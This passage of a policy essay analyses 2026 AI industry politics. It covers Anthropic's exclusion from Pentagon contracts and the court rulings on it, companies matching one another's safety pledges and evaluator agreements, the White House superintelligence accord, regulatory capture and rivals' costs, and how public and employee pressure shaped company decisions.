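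Competitors did support Anthropic on the designation itself, which threatened them all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). That would have hurt Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell to the Pentagon and deal with Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Microsoft also filed one and urged a negotiated settlement (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*).

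Despite their support, they did not turn down the work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and a smaller company, Reflection. Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, points out that signing so many competitors could give the government leverage over Anthropic. Four of the seven own, or have agreed to buy, shares in Anthropic, but still took contracts it had been shut out of.

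Courts have disagreed about the government's motive. In August a California judge struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

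Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely. If the ruling stands, developers will know that refusing a term can get them excluded, and they will find it harder to hold even a tacit common line against the government.

### Safety as a selling point

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, it said the contract had more safeguards than any earlier classified agreement, "including Anthropic's", and accused other developers of weakening their models' protections for national security work. Few outsiders could read the full contracts to check these claims.

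Developers also match one another's promises. When Anthropic pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the access its employees have, Altman promised the same within hours. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

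Under Apollo's terms, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

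A developer can match a rival's safety pledge but give evaluators less access, much as a seller can match a competitor's price with an inferior product. Customers notice the pledge at once, but they learn about the access only if somebody reads the terms. Competition over reputation may therefore lead developers to make promises faster than they improve safety.

### National rules and the White House accord

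Almost everyone in the dispute says they want national rules, but they disagree about what those rules should do, so a national law would benefit only the companies that like its contents. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports that Altman wants consistent federal safety requirements. Amodei wants a law that also sets speed limits, while Leading the Future wants a lighter national framework. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that a central disagreement between the political committees is whether federal rules should override state laws.

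The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, avoided most of these disagreements. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

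The one-page document asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

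The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's call for joint pacing. At the signing, Trump described AI as a contest with one winner and probably no second place. The accord is therefore poor evidence of a joint slowdown, but the regular meetings could help the companies understand one another's plans.

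A common standard can also weaken competition over safety, because no company looks worse than the others for stopping at the minimum. OpenAI has described its November evaluator agreements as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. But nobody has shown that the signatories promised one another, as the German carmakers did, to do no more than the minimum.

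### Regulatory capture and rivals' costs

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies with billions of dollars at stake follow every draft of a rule, but most people have too little at stake to read one. Officials may also rely on the industry for information and future jobs. The risk is considerable in AI because developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and because the accord lets the signatories develop the standards.

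Established companies can gain from a rule that raises their own costs if it raises their rivals' costs more. The table uses the earlier example, in which a frontier model's better result is worth $15 more per task than an open-weight model's. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the leaders' costs.

| Rule | Price of the open model | Leaders' cost | Leaders' highest price | Leaders' highest margin |
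|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $8 | $21 | $13 |
| Covers all models and adds $3 to the open model's price | $9 | $9 | $24 | $15 |
| Covers only the most capable models | $6 | $9 | $21 | $12 |

The leaders keep the extra $2 from the broad rule only if they don't undercut one another. If they do so until prices approach $9, customers of frontier models pay about $1 more and the leaders gain little. Rules that burden outsiders are therefore most valuable to leaders who also limit competition among themselves.

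### How to tell the companies' motives apart

Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News, in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, that the group backs candidates who understand the need for national rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group wants to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether. A strict national law that replaced state laws would test both explanations. The group should be willing to accept such a law if its main concern is conflicting state rules. Fighting the law as hard as it fought Bores would make Haworth's explanation more plausible.

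Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that entrench its lead. The most useful evidence for judging this would be which developers a proposed rule covers and who pays for it. Amodei's waiting period would apply to frontier developers, including Anthropic, so it resembles the narrow rule in the table, which reduces the leaders' margin. Anthropic's campaign against distillation is weaker evidence of its motives, because it serves both the company's profits and its safety aims.

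Decisions that lose a company money are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. Anthropic says its exclusion from military contracts has cost it billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though this is its own estimate. A company that cared only about the government's favour would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. But refusing them also won Anthropic customers, so principle was not the only possible reason.

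Internal documents would be even better evidence. If a company's lobbyists privately asked for a rule because small competitors could not afford to comply with it, the company's public arguments about safety would matter much less. The subscribers' lawsuit could uncover some documents about the proposed slowdown.

### Whether public opinion changed what companies did

In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, but that question combined AI with local disputes over construction and electricity. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) found a few days before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their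 votes. These polls measured attitudes to the technology, which may differ from trust in particular companies.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract is the clearest case of a company changing course. PC Gamer's *We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent after the announcement. Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and many OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data such as phone location records. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

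The concession was real but limited. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording a significant improvement on surveillance, but noted that it did not address concerns about autonomous weapons. Other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce it. OpenAI kept the contract. Staff and customers put pressure on the company at the same time, so nobody can tell whose pressure mattered more, and the 295 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the usual number of uninstalls.

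Competition probably made the users' protest against OpenAI more effective. They could switch to Claude within minutes, and Anthropic had refused the terms they objected to. If Anthropic had accepted the same terms, leaving OpenAI would have been a weaker protest.

Employees also seem to have influenced political spending. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future amid heavy pushback from OpenAI's staff after the Bores race. Ron Conway, an investor and the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

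The political networks became more cautious as the election approached. HR NEWS relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest had spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes this caution to public hostility, but Leading the Future also thought its money would do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. It intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign.
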